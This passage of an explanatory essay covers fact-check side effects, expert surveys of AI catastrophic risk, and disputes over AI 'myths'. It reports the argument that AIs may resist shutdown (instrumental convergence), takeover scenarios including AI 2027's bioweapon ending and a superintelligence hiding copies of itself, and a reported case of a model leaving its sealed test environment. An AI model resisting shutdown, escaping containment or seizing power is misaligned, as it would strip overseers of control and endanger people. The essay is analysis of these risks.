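
### Doubt spreads to accurate information

A mistaken warning can damage people's understanding of the facts before anyone withdraws it. Someone who hears that a source contains errors, but not which ones, may discard its accurate statements too, which psychologists call the *tainted truth effect*.

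In April 2017 researchers tested this on 434 American adults, who watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress. Participants then read a news article about the speeches that was accurate, partly false or too vague to help. Afterward, some saw a general warning that some of the article was inaccurate. Finally, everyone answered 20 questions about the video.

For people who had read the accurate article, the warning was false. Without the warning, they scored about 17 percentage points higher on one set of nine facts than people who had read the vague article. The warning reduced this advantage by about 8 points. On the other 11 facts, it reduced a 16-point advantage by about 5 points, which could have been chance. The warning also lowered the article's credibility by roughly 0.6 points on a five-point scale, whether or not the article contained errors.

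The experiment tested memory within a single sitting, and the warning was vague. A myth label identifies the claim it rejects, so it might do less damage than a vague warning to the statements around it.

Accurate fact-checks can also have side effects. In 2022 another team showed imitation Facebook posts to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The posts contained fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation or news about how common misinformation is, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated the accuracy of true and false claims from 1 to 4. The table shows how the fact-checks changed those ratings. In Hong Kong none of the posts had a reliable effect.

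| Country and type of fact-check | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| United States, emphasising who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| United States, emphasising the claim itself | −0.37 | no reliable change |
| Poland, emphasising who made the claim | −0.21 | no reliable change |
| Poland, emphasising the claim itself | −0.29 | −0.16 |

Most of the tips and news coverage made people doubt true claims about as much as the fact-checks did, but they either reduced belief in false claims less or did not reliably reduce it.

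In the first row, the benefit is more than three times the harm, but people read many more true claims than false ones. Suppose that every point of belief matters equally and that a share *f* of the claims a person reads are false. The fact-check then reduces her total error only if

0.35 × *f* > 0.11 × (1 − *f*),

which requires *f* to be above about 24%. Few people's reading contains that much falsehood. On the other hand, some false beliefs are far more dangerous than a little extra doubt about true ones, and a week later the researchers could no longer find either effect in the United States. The posts also had little effect on trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions. Another experiment, in India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, found that corrections in user comments did not affect belief in other posts at all, though those corrections also did little to reduce belief in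 the false posts.

### Did reversals lower trust in science after the pandemic?

Many commentators blame overconfident health advice for a loss of trust in science since 2020. The experiments make that plausible, but they measured reactions to a single message, usually within minutes. Trust may also have fallen because of lockdowns, deaths, party politics or false claims about the authorities. In a survey that followed Americans from April to October 2020, falling trust was more strongly associated with partisan media and mistaken beliefs about the crisis than with bad personal experiences.

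Comparisons between countries do not clearly support the common view that candour about uncertainty protects trust. *National health governance, science and the media* contrasts Germany, where politicians repeatedly stressed how little they knew, with Sweden, where officials thought that talking about uncertainty might frighten people. Between the first and second waves, confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell by 0.36 points in Germany and by only 0.14 in Sweden. It fell most, by 0.73, in the United Kingdom, whose government had claimed early on to be following the science. The three countries differed in so many other ways that these figures are weak evidence for or against candour.

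Surveys can ask people why they lost trust, but people don't always know. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of these people blamed incomprehensible messages, and about 61% felt that key information was missing, including about uncertainty. Some may have been sceptical already and found a respectable reason afterwards. *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2026 survey of South African internet users, asked about changes in trust, and fewer than half of respondents mentioned any effect of the pandemic. Those who did mostly reported a loss or little change.

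### Are reversals too rare to matter?

Defenders of firm verdicts can reply that most such verdicts are right and that hesitation can lead to deaths. According to Rosen, the claims Facebook removed in 2020 included one that drinking bleach cures the virus, which does not call for a balanced discussion. That April, Facebook put warnings on about 50 million posts, based on roughly 7,500 fact-checking articles. If 1% of those articles had been wrong, about 500,000 posts would have carried a mistaken warning and 49.5 million a correct one.

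An overall error rate, however, is a poor guide to how often verdicts on disputed claims are wrong. Suppose fact-checkers issue 1,000 verdicts, 900 on settled matters like bleach and 100 on questions that divide specialists. If they make no errors on the first group and 10 on the second, 1% of all their verdicts are wrong, but 10% of those on contested questions are. The second figure is the relevant one for someone about to call a contested claim a myth, including the claims about AI discussed in a later section.

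Firm language is worth the risk of a reversal if it changes behaviour enough in the meantime. Let *g* be the immediate gain in compliance from sounding certain, *q* the chance that later evidence contradicts the message, and *d* the extra compliance lost if that happens. If the periods before and after the contradiction matter equally, certainty pays when

*g* > *q* × *d*.

In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, *d* was about 0.34 standard deviations and *g* was close to zero, so even a small chance of being wrong would make expressing certainty the worse choice. If *g* were instead 0.05, certainty would be better as long as *q* was below about 15%. For bleach, *q* is practically zero. In an emergency, the next few days may also matter more than the following year, which favours a firm message.

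An agency can sometimes give a firm instruction without a firm verdict. In March 2020 WHO could have said that it did not yet know whether the virus spread through the air and that people should open windows in the meantime. Opening a window takes so little effort that the advice would have made sense even if airborne spread had seemed unlikely. WHO's premature verdict instead gave people a reason to skip this easy precaution.

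## How far do AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk, and why?

AI experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ by more than a factor of a hundred. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two extremes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero. Most researchers fall in between, many near 5%. Some of the spread comes from how survey questions are worded and who is asked. But experts would still disagree if they all answered the same question, because they expect different things from AI.

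### What researchers thought in 2023

The most frequently cited figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and are now three years old. In autumn 2023 the researchers contacted people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. Each participant saw one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

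| What would cause the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

On the first version, half the respondents gave 5% or less, but at least a quarter gave 19% or more. These high answers pulled the mean up to more than three times the median. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version.

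Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people. They assigned probabilities to outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the latter. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, though one in ten respondents gave it at least 25%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

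### What has moved since

Researchers still use the 2023 survey as a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the survey's respondents with 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models' estimate is not independent evidence, because they learned from what people have written. In October 2025, AI Impacts, which runs the survey, was still promising the results of a 2024 repeat in its *FAQ*.

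The Forecasting Research Institute has newer figures from a panel it surveys regularly. The panel's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel also includes members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In May and June 2026 the institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates under two assumptions about progress.

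| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures can't show whether fear of extinction has grown since 2023, because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction, and AI could in principle disempower people permanently without killing them.

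They do show how much depends on the speed of progress. Suppose an expert accepts both estimates for 2100 and, for simplicity, thinks progress must be either slow or rapid. If she gives rapid progress a probability of *r*, her overall estimate is

10% × *r* + 2% × (1 − *r*).

That comes to 3.6% if *r* is 20% and 8.4% if *r* is 80%. Two experts who disagreed only about speed would therefore differ by more than a factor of two.

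The panel has raised its forecast of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a ten-level scale of technological importance on which credit cards rank 7 and the rise of humans ranks 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. A higher level could mean greater benefits, greater harm or both.

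Even these experts may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

Support for slowing AI down may also have grown. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

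### How the question changes the answer

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet the 2023 respondents who were asked about losing control gave a median of 10%, and those who were asked the general question gave 5%. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

Grace and colleagues describe a more extreme example from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower after they read the odds of some improbable events. AI Impacts doubts that the researchers' 5% reflects such tiny probabilities, because someone who meant one in a million would more naturally have entered 0% or 1%. But it concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment, so journalists who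 shorten the result to "a 5% chance of human extinction" are claiming more than the survey found.

Surveys give a very different impression when they ask open-ended questions. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Karanam calls this a corrective to media hype. The result does show that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Another 4% named aligning or controlling AI, which is closely related to existential risk.

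The meaning of "catastrophe" varies just as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), they judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic. The definition they used included a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses, which a severe cyberattack might cause without killing anyone.

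Estimates also depend on the time horizon. Assuming slow AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a catastrophe was 25 times as likely by 2100 as by 2030. A headline that quotes one of these estimates without its date could make the same experts sound either relaxed or worried.

Researchers can also misreport their own questions. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute had to correct its account of the panel's early results because it had presented predictions of how panellists would vote as probabilities of the events themselves. A panellist might be certain that AI progress will be rapid but expect only 30% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Reporting her answer as a 30% chance of rapid progress would misstate her view.

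### Did worried researchers skew the results?

Only 15% of those invited took the 2023 survey, so the respondents may not have been typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey's framing and its links to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI.

AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that worried people produced the 5% median. The survey invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. Some kinds of bias could still be present, but a small group of very worried respondents is unlikely to have moved the median.

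*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who chose to attend an event about AI risk at Harvard University, and got very different answers. Before the event, attendees' mean estimate was 50.5% and their median was in the 40–60% range. They chose from ranges rather than entering a number, and the wording differed slightly, but self-selection probably explains much of the difference.

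Survey results can also vary by profession. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The two surveys may have used slightly different definitions of AGI, but an expert who expects it within a few years expects much less time to solve any safety problems than one who expects it around 2050.

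### Do sceptics simply know less about the arguments?

To find out why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The table shows how many agreed with five statements and each group's average rating on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

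| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
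| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the others. Field calls this cluster of beliefs the view of AI as a "controllable tool" and contrasts it with the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People with the second view take catastrophic risk more seriously and expect AI to have self-preservation drives. The clusters show which beliefs go together, but not that experts fall into two separate camps. Many averages are near the middle of the scale. The percentages also imply that at least a fifth of respondents thought both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

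Field suggests that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments for catastrophic risk. He asked about concepts including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. For example, a system that runs a warehouse cannot ship parcels if someone turns it off, so resisting shutdown could help it meet its goal even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

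Field writes in his summary that 78% of respondents agreed with the last statement in the table and that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In his detailed results, however, the 21% are those who knew the concept well or fairly well, and another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Even this may not be an effect of knowledge, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Much of the correlation may also come from the ten or so safety researchers, who were both well informed and worried.

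Knowing a term is also a poor measure of knowing the idea behind it. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most barely knew the technical term for the argument. Among those who did know the term, 29% still thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field tested the effect of information more directly by having participants read one of four texts: three warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and a news story that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, and the texts had no reliably different effects. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this stage. But in the 2023 survey, too, researchers who had thought little about the subject had the same median answer as everyone else. Unfamiliarity with safety research seems to be associated with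 doubt more than it causes it.

The safety researchers, for their part, were less familiar with some standard machine learning methods. If unfamiliarity were enough to discredit the sceptics, it would also count against some of the worried experts.

### Do the people building AI know best?

Employees of the leading AI companies see unreleased systems and internal test results, so they may notice dangers before anyone else. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. CBS News (2026) then reported that another Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top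 AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join such companies. Colleagues also influence one another, so ten worried employees of one company are weaker evidence than ten researchers who became worried independently. Warnings can serve an employer's interests by making its product seem powerful or encouraging rules that burden smaller rivals, though they can also bring lawsuits and regulation that hurt the company. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether company leaders' calls for a slowdown are "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". Someone who resigns has less to gain financially from a warning, but may still share former colleagues' assumptions.

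Working in the AI industry does not generally seem to make people more alarmed. Karanam found that existential risk was the main worry of about 3% of researchers in both industry and academia, and Field's industry respondents were the most likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Probably few of them worked on the most advanced models. According to Tech Brew (2025), the University College London survey team complained that the "loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out the range of opinion among researchers.

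Forecasting a catastrophe requires more than knowing how AI systems work. Outsiders also can't check a report of private fears, though they can check published test results or survey employees anonymously.

### Why months of argument changed so little

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The concerned group gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the sceptics gave it 0.12%.

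The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers could narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study.

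Probability theory suggests why one piece of news could not do much more. A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25 to 1, and a 0.12% chance to odds of about 0.0012 to 1. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If both groups instead saw alarming evidence that was 10 times as likely, and interpreted it in the same way, the sceptics would rise to about 1.2% and the concerned group to about 71%, so the gap would widen. Equally strong reassuring evidence would lower the concerned group to about 2.4% and nearly close the gap.

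Both groups had read and argued at length, so lack of information did not explain their disagreement. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) attributes it mainly to differing views about the more distant future and about who bears the burden of proof. People who treat extinction as an extraordinary claim start with a very low estimate and want strong evidence before raising it, while those who think that building machines more capable than humans is dangerous by default want strong evidence of safety. News about current models does little to settle which starting point is right.

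The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights sceptics who see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. The wider definition of harm must explain some of the convergence, but the convergence still suggests that many sceptics doubt the speed of the danger more than its possibility. However, the institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so their reasons may not be typical of AI researchers.

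More recent forecasts suggest that people also disagree about the risk because they differ on whether a smaller disaster would come first and lead governments to act. In the 2026 panel, some forecasters thought such warnings would prevent a catastrophe from killing a tenth of humanity.

### What nearly all sides accept

Few experts on either side think AI safety research is a waste of time. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give it higher priority, and only 17% of Field's respondents thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel also agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves people less time to adapt. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

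Experts who agree that the work matters still disagree about how urgent it is and how fast AI should advance. In 2023, a majority of survey respondents called the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI do what people actually want, very important or among the most important in the field. But they did not generally consider work on it more valuable than work on other AI problems. Faster progress would have made 38% most optimistic, slower progress 35%, and the current speed 27%. Experts also disagree about whether AI systems will develop goals of their own and whether people will always be able to switch them off.

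In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers also said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers in the same survey gave a median chance of at least 5% to human extinction or something similarly bad, though a journalist could quote the 55% figure alone to support calling the risk a myth.

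## Which AI risk claims have been called myths, and does the label fit?

People on every side of the AI debate use the word "myth". Safety campaigners apply it to misreadings of their views, sceptics to superintelligence, critics of the industry to companies' promises, and defenders of data centres to worries about water. The label fits some narrow claims about what people now know or what AI now does, but not most forecasts of catastrophe. Many writers who dismiss those forecasts are disputing how likely catastrophe is or how much priority it deserves.

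### A list of myths from people who worry

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. The institute separates misunderstandings from controversies "where the world's leading experts disagree", such as when human-level AI will arrive and whether people should welcome it.

One of the myths is that we know superhuman AI will arrive this century, and another is that we know it won't. In a 2015 poll that the institute cites, AI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2045, but some guessed hundreds of years or more. Disagreement that wide is good evidence that nobody knows, so a writer can call both claims false without making a forecast.

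Other entries correct misreadings of researchers' concerns. Newspapers often illustrated warnings about AI with armed robots, and the institute replies that researchers worry about competent machines with the wrong goals, whether or not they are conscious or malicious or have bodies. "Myth" is a fair word for this error because it is a factual mistake about what researchers believe.

The list is weaker where the institute takes a side in a dispute. The institute calls it a myth that machines can't control humans, arguing that humans control tigers by being smarter. "The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk", published in Noema in 2023, rejects this kind of reasoning. It points out that the spread of plants probably helped cause the Late Devonian mass extinction, in which many species more intelligent than plants died out. The example shows that a species can destroy others without being smarter,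 but it doesn't show that people could control a machine much smarter than themselves. The question therefore remains open and doesn't belong on a list of myths.

### Is general intelligence an illusion?

Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, is subtitled "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". The Internet Governance Project (2024), Mueller's own institute, summarised his case as three fallacies behind fears of AGI: that a machine could have a single, general intelligence like a human's, that it would have human-like goals such as survival, and that superior calculation would give it power. Malone, reporting on the article for the Georgia Institute of Technology, adds that AI can't survive or act in the physical world on its own.

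Mueller is right that people often project human motives onto machines. But the usual argument for expecting self-preservation, instrumental convergence, does not depend on human motives. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, base it only on the fact that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a side in this debate.)

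The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar objection to the idea of general intelligence. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. This suggests that AI abilities improve together, though some skills could still lag far behind.

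Even if Mueller is right about AGI, some of the danger remains. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish AI that pursues its own goals from AI that people misuse, and misuse does not require general intelligence. They describe a drug-design system that researchers easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A forecaster could also drop the term "AGI" and ask whether machines will outperform people at hacking, biology and persuasion. Mueller is therefore challenging a disputed concept and an underlying probability that is also disputed. Neuroscience News nevertheless published Malone's article with the words "existential threat debunked" in its web address.

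Critics of the AI industry use similar language for a different purpose. The AI Now Institute writes of an "AGI mythology" and says companies have built their pitch to investors around AI's supposed power to transform society. Tech Policy Press calls AGI a "poorly defined, fuzzy concept" with an outsized influence on policy. Both could be right about how companies use the idea, but a forecast can still come true even if companies profit from it.

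### An "illusion" that turns out to be a low priority

The headline of a Noema article calls AI's existential risk an illusion, but its writers say that extinction caused by a superintelligent AI is "not an impossibility". They consider it extremely unlikely and conclude that the risk should not be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they support some research into it.

Their best argument is that AI depends on people. Humans mine the metals, make the chips, build the power stations and lay the cables, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy. Robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and people could reconsider at each step towards such an economy. Others have put the point more bluntly. Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, Google's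 former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was himself warning of an existential risk from AI, mainly through misuse.)

Swoboda and colleagues answer that most of these checkpoints would fail against a real superintelligence. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. They think people have a better chance of stopping before building one, but only if people recognise the danger in time and cooperate. As a discouraging precedent, they note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

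This reply partly depends on a definition. Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence as greatly exceeding humans in virtually every field, including planning and persuasion, so by definition it would outwit its guards. But they don't show that developers would reach such a system without first building weaker ones that made detectable attempts to escape. People who expect detectable early attempts have more reason to rely on checkpoints than people who expect a sudden jump in ability.

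The writers in Noema also argue that attention is finite, so worrying about extinction distracts people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist but find little evidence of this distraction. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But one state's record can't show how researchers or journalists divide their time.

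The Noema essay compares concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. That objection applies to someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-billion chance and calls the loss infinite, but someone who gives it 5%, the median in the 2023 survey, can justify concern with ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. The essay also argues that most AI researchers must consider extinction a remote possibility, since few wanted to stop their work or have governments control it tightly. The more recent survey, in which most AI researchers favoured a slowdown or a halt, weakens that argument.

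### "Not going to kill all humans by 2030"

In September 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that they need not worry about "that particular scenario". He rejects the scenario of extinction by 2030 but thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually.

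Marcus's main objection is that even if a machine were superintelligent and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill every human being. He says he has never seen a sophisticated answer, and he thinks people who forecast extinction underestimate humanity and know little about war.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with a forecasting group, is one attempt at an answer. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the scenario's grimmer ending, in which an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. The AI avoids a conventional war, but it would have to do many difficult things without a serious failure.

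According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but they disagree about whether humans would die out as a result. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger against claims of extinction than against claims of a permanent loss of control.

Marcus is on firm ground about the date, since few experts expect a catastrophe before 2030. But ruling out an early date does little to reduce the long-run risk. Assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median chance of 1% to a catastrophe by 2030 and 10% to one by 2100. If someone who accepted both figures learned for certain that nothing would happen by 2030, and learned nothing else, her estimate for 2100 would become

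(10 − 1) ÷ (100 − 1) ≈ 9.1%.

Readers may still think the wider claim has been rebutted. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, recommends Marcus's article as thoughtful, then dismisses extinction by superintelligent AI altogether as a doom scenario he wishes would disappear. Marcus is more cautious. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, about a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that forecasts extinction, he advised, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as disagreeing with Coxon about timing but finding Coxon's account of the AI companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that in October Marcus predicted AI would lead to deaths and called for more regulation.

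In his headline, Marcus rejects an improbable prediction tied to a particular date. That doesn't settle the wider claim, whose probability is disputed. Lawfare, reviewing the same book, identifies three open questions on which the wider claim depends: how hard it is to make AI do what people want, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

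### Objecting to the story rather than the odds

The science writer Philip Ball has published two attacks on the warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger are sincere. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and Ball complains that nobody asked how he arrived at that number, which seems to Ball "plucked out of thin air". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says that the real counter-argument is about framing, not numbers or probabilities. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a "myth of super-smart men" whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that journalists therefore defer to them.

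A myth in this sense is a flattering story that a group tells about itself, so survey results or test scores could hardly refute it. Ball makes a strong case that interviewers should have asked for reasons, but a badly supported estimate may still be too low. His headline also contains a forecast that AI will not kill us all, which needs as much support as Hubinger's.

Ball is more specific about an incident that Coxon gave CNN as an example of the danger. An OpenAI model that was supposed to stay in a sealed test environment reached Hugging Face, an outside platform. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI's security. She points out that the usual safeguards were off, that engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet, and that operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

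Swoboda and colleagues call the general version of this reasoning the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, if AI becomes dangerous only through human carelessness or malice, people should work on those failings and don't need to do much research on machines that seize power. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every possible mistake counts as human frailty, it is trivially true that people could prevent disaster by avoiding mistakes, but if only certain mistakes count, people have to study the disasters to find out which ones. Mitchell's account of the incident supports both sides, because it makes the model look less like a runaway machine but also shows that an off switch doesn't help if nobody is watching the model.

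Ball mainly wants governments to deal with fraud, deepfakes and other present harms, so he mostly disputes a priority and the credibility of those who set it. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, likewise argues that apocalyptic predictions feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's need for capital. Marcus believes the same. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the warnings caused the investment, because ChatGPT's success could explain both.

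### How much water does AI use?

Claims about AI's water use are easier to check because they concern the present. In September 2026, *Data center water myth debunked*, an episode of a popular American technology show, said that headlines about AI "guzzling all our water" don't hold up. Lazar (2026) also called such worries myths in *Data centers, water myths, and what the numbers really say*. The literal claim that AI uses all our water is false. Whether narrower claims are true depends on what people count and where they look.

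A single user's AI queries use little water. CBS News' *How much water does AI really use?* (2026) reports Google's figure of five drops for a typical query. Sinclair (2026), in *Put Down that Latte*, cites an estimate from Enverus, an energy consultancy that also serves data centres. Enverus calculated that someone who spends $25 a month on advanced language models accounts for about 1.9 gallons of water, including the water needed to generate the electricity. Its corresponding figure for household electricity was 31 gallons, assuming that all the power came from natural gas.

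The two AI estimates measure different things. Five drops is about a quarter of a millilitre, so 1.9 gallons would be enough for nearly 29,000 of Google's typical queries, far more than most people send in a month. An estimate can change a lot depending on whether it includes the water used to generate electricity. Live Science's *AI's water use is a problem* suggests solar or wind power as a remedy, which makes sense only if generating the electricity uses much of the water.

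Totals sound more alarming. *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026) puts the total at 10.4 million acre-feet (roughly 3.4 trillion gallons), reportedly more than all the cities in California use. If that is a yearly figure, it equals the water use of about 149 billion people using AI at Enverus's rate, or roughly 18 times the world's population. Data centres do much besides answer AI queries, and some water statistics count water that users later return to a river. But the gap is so large that at least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something very different.

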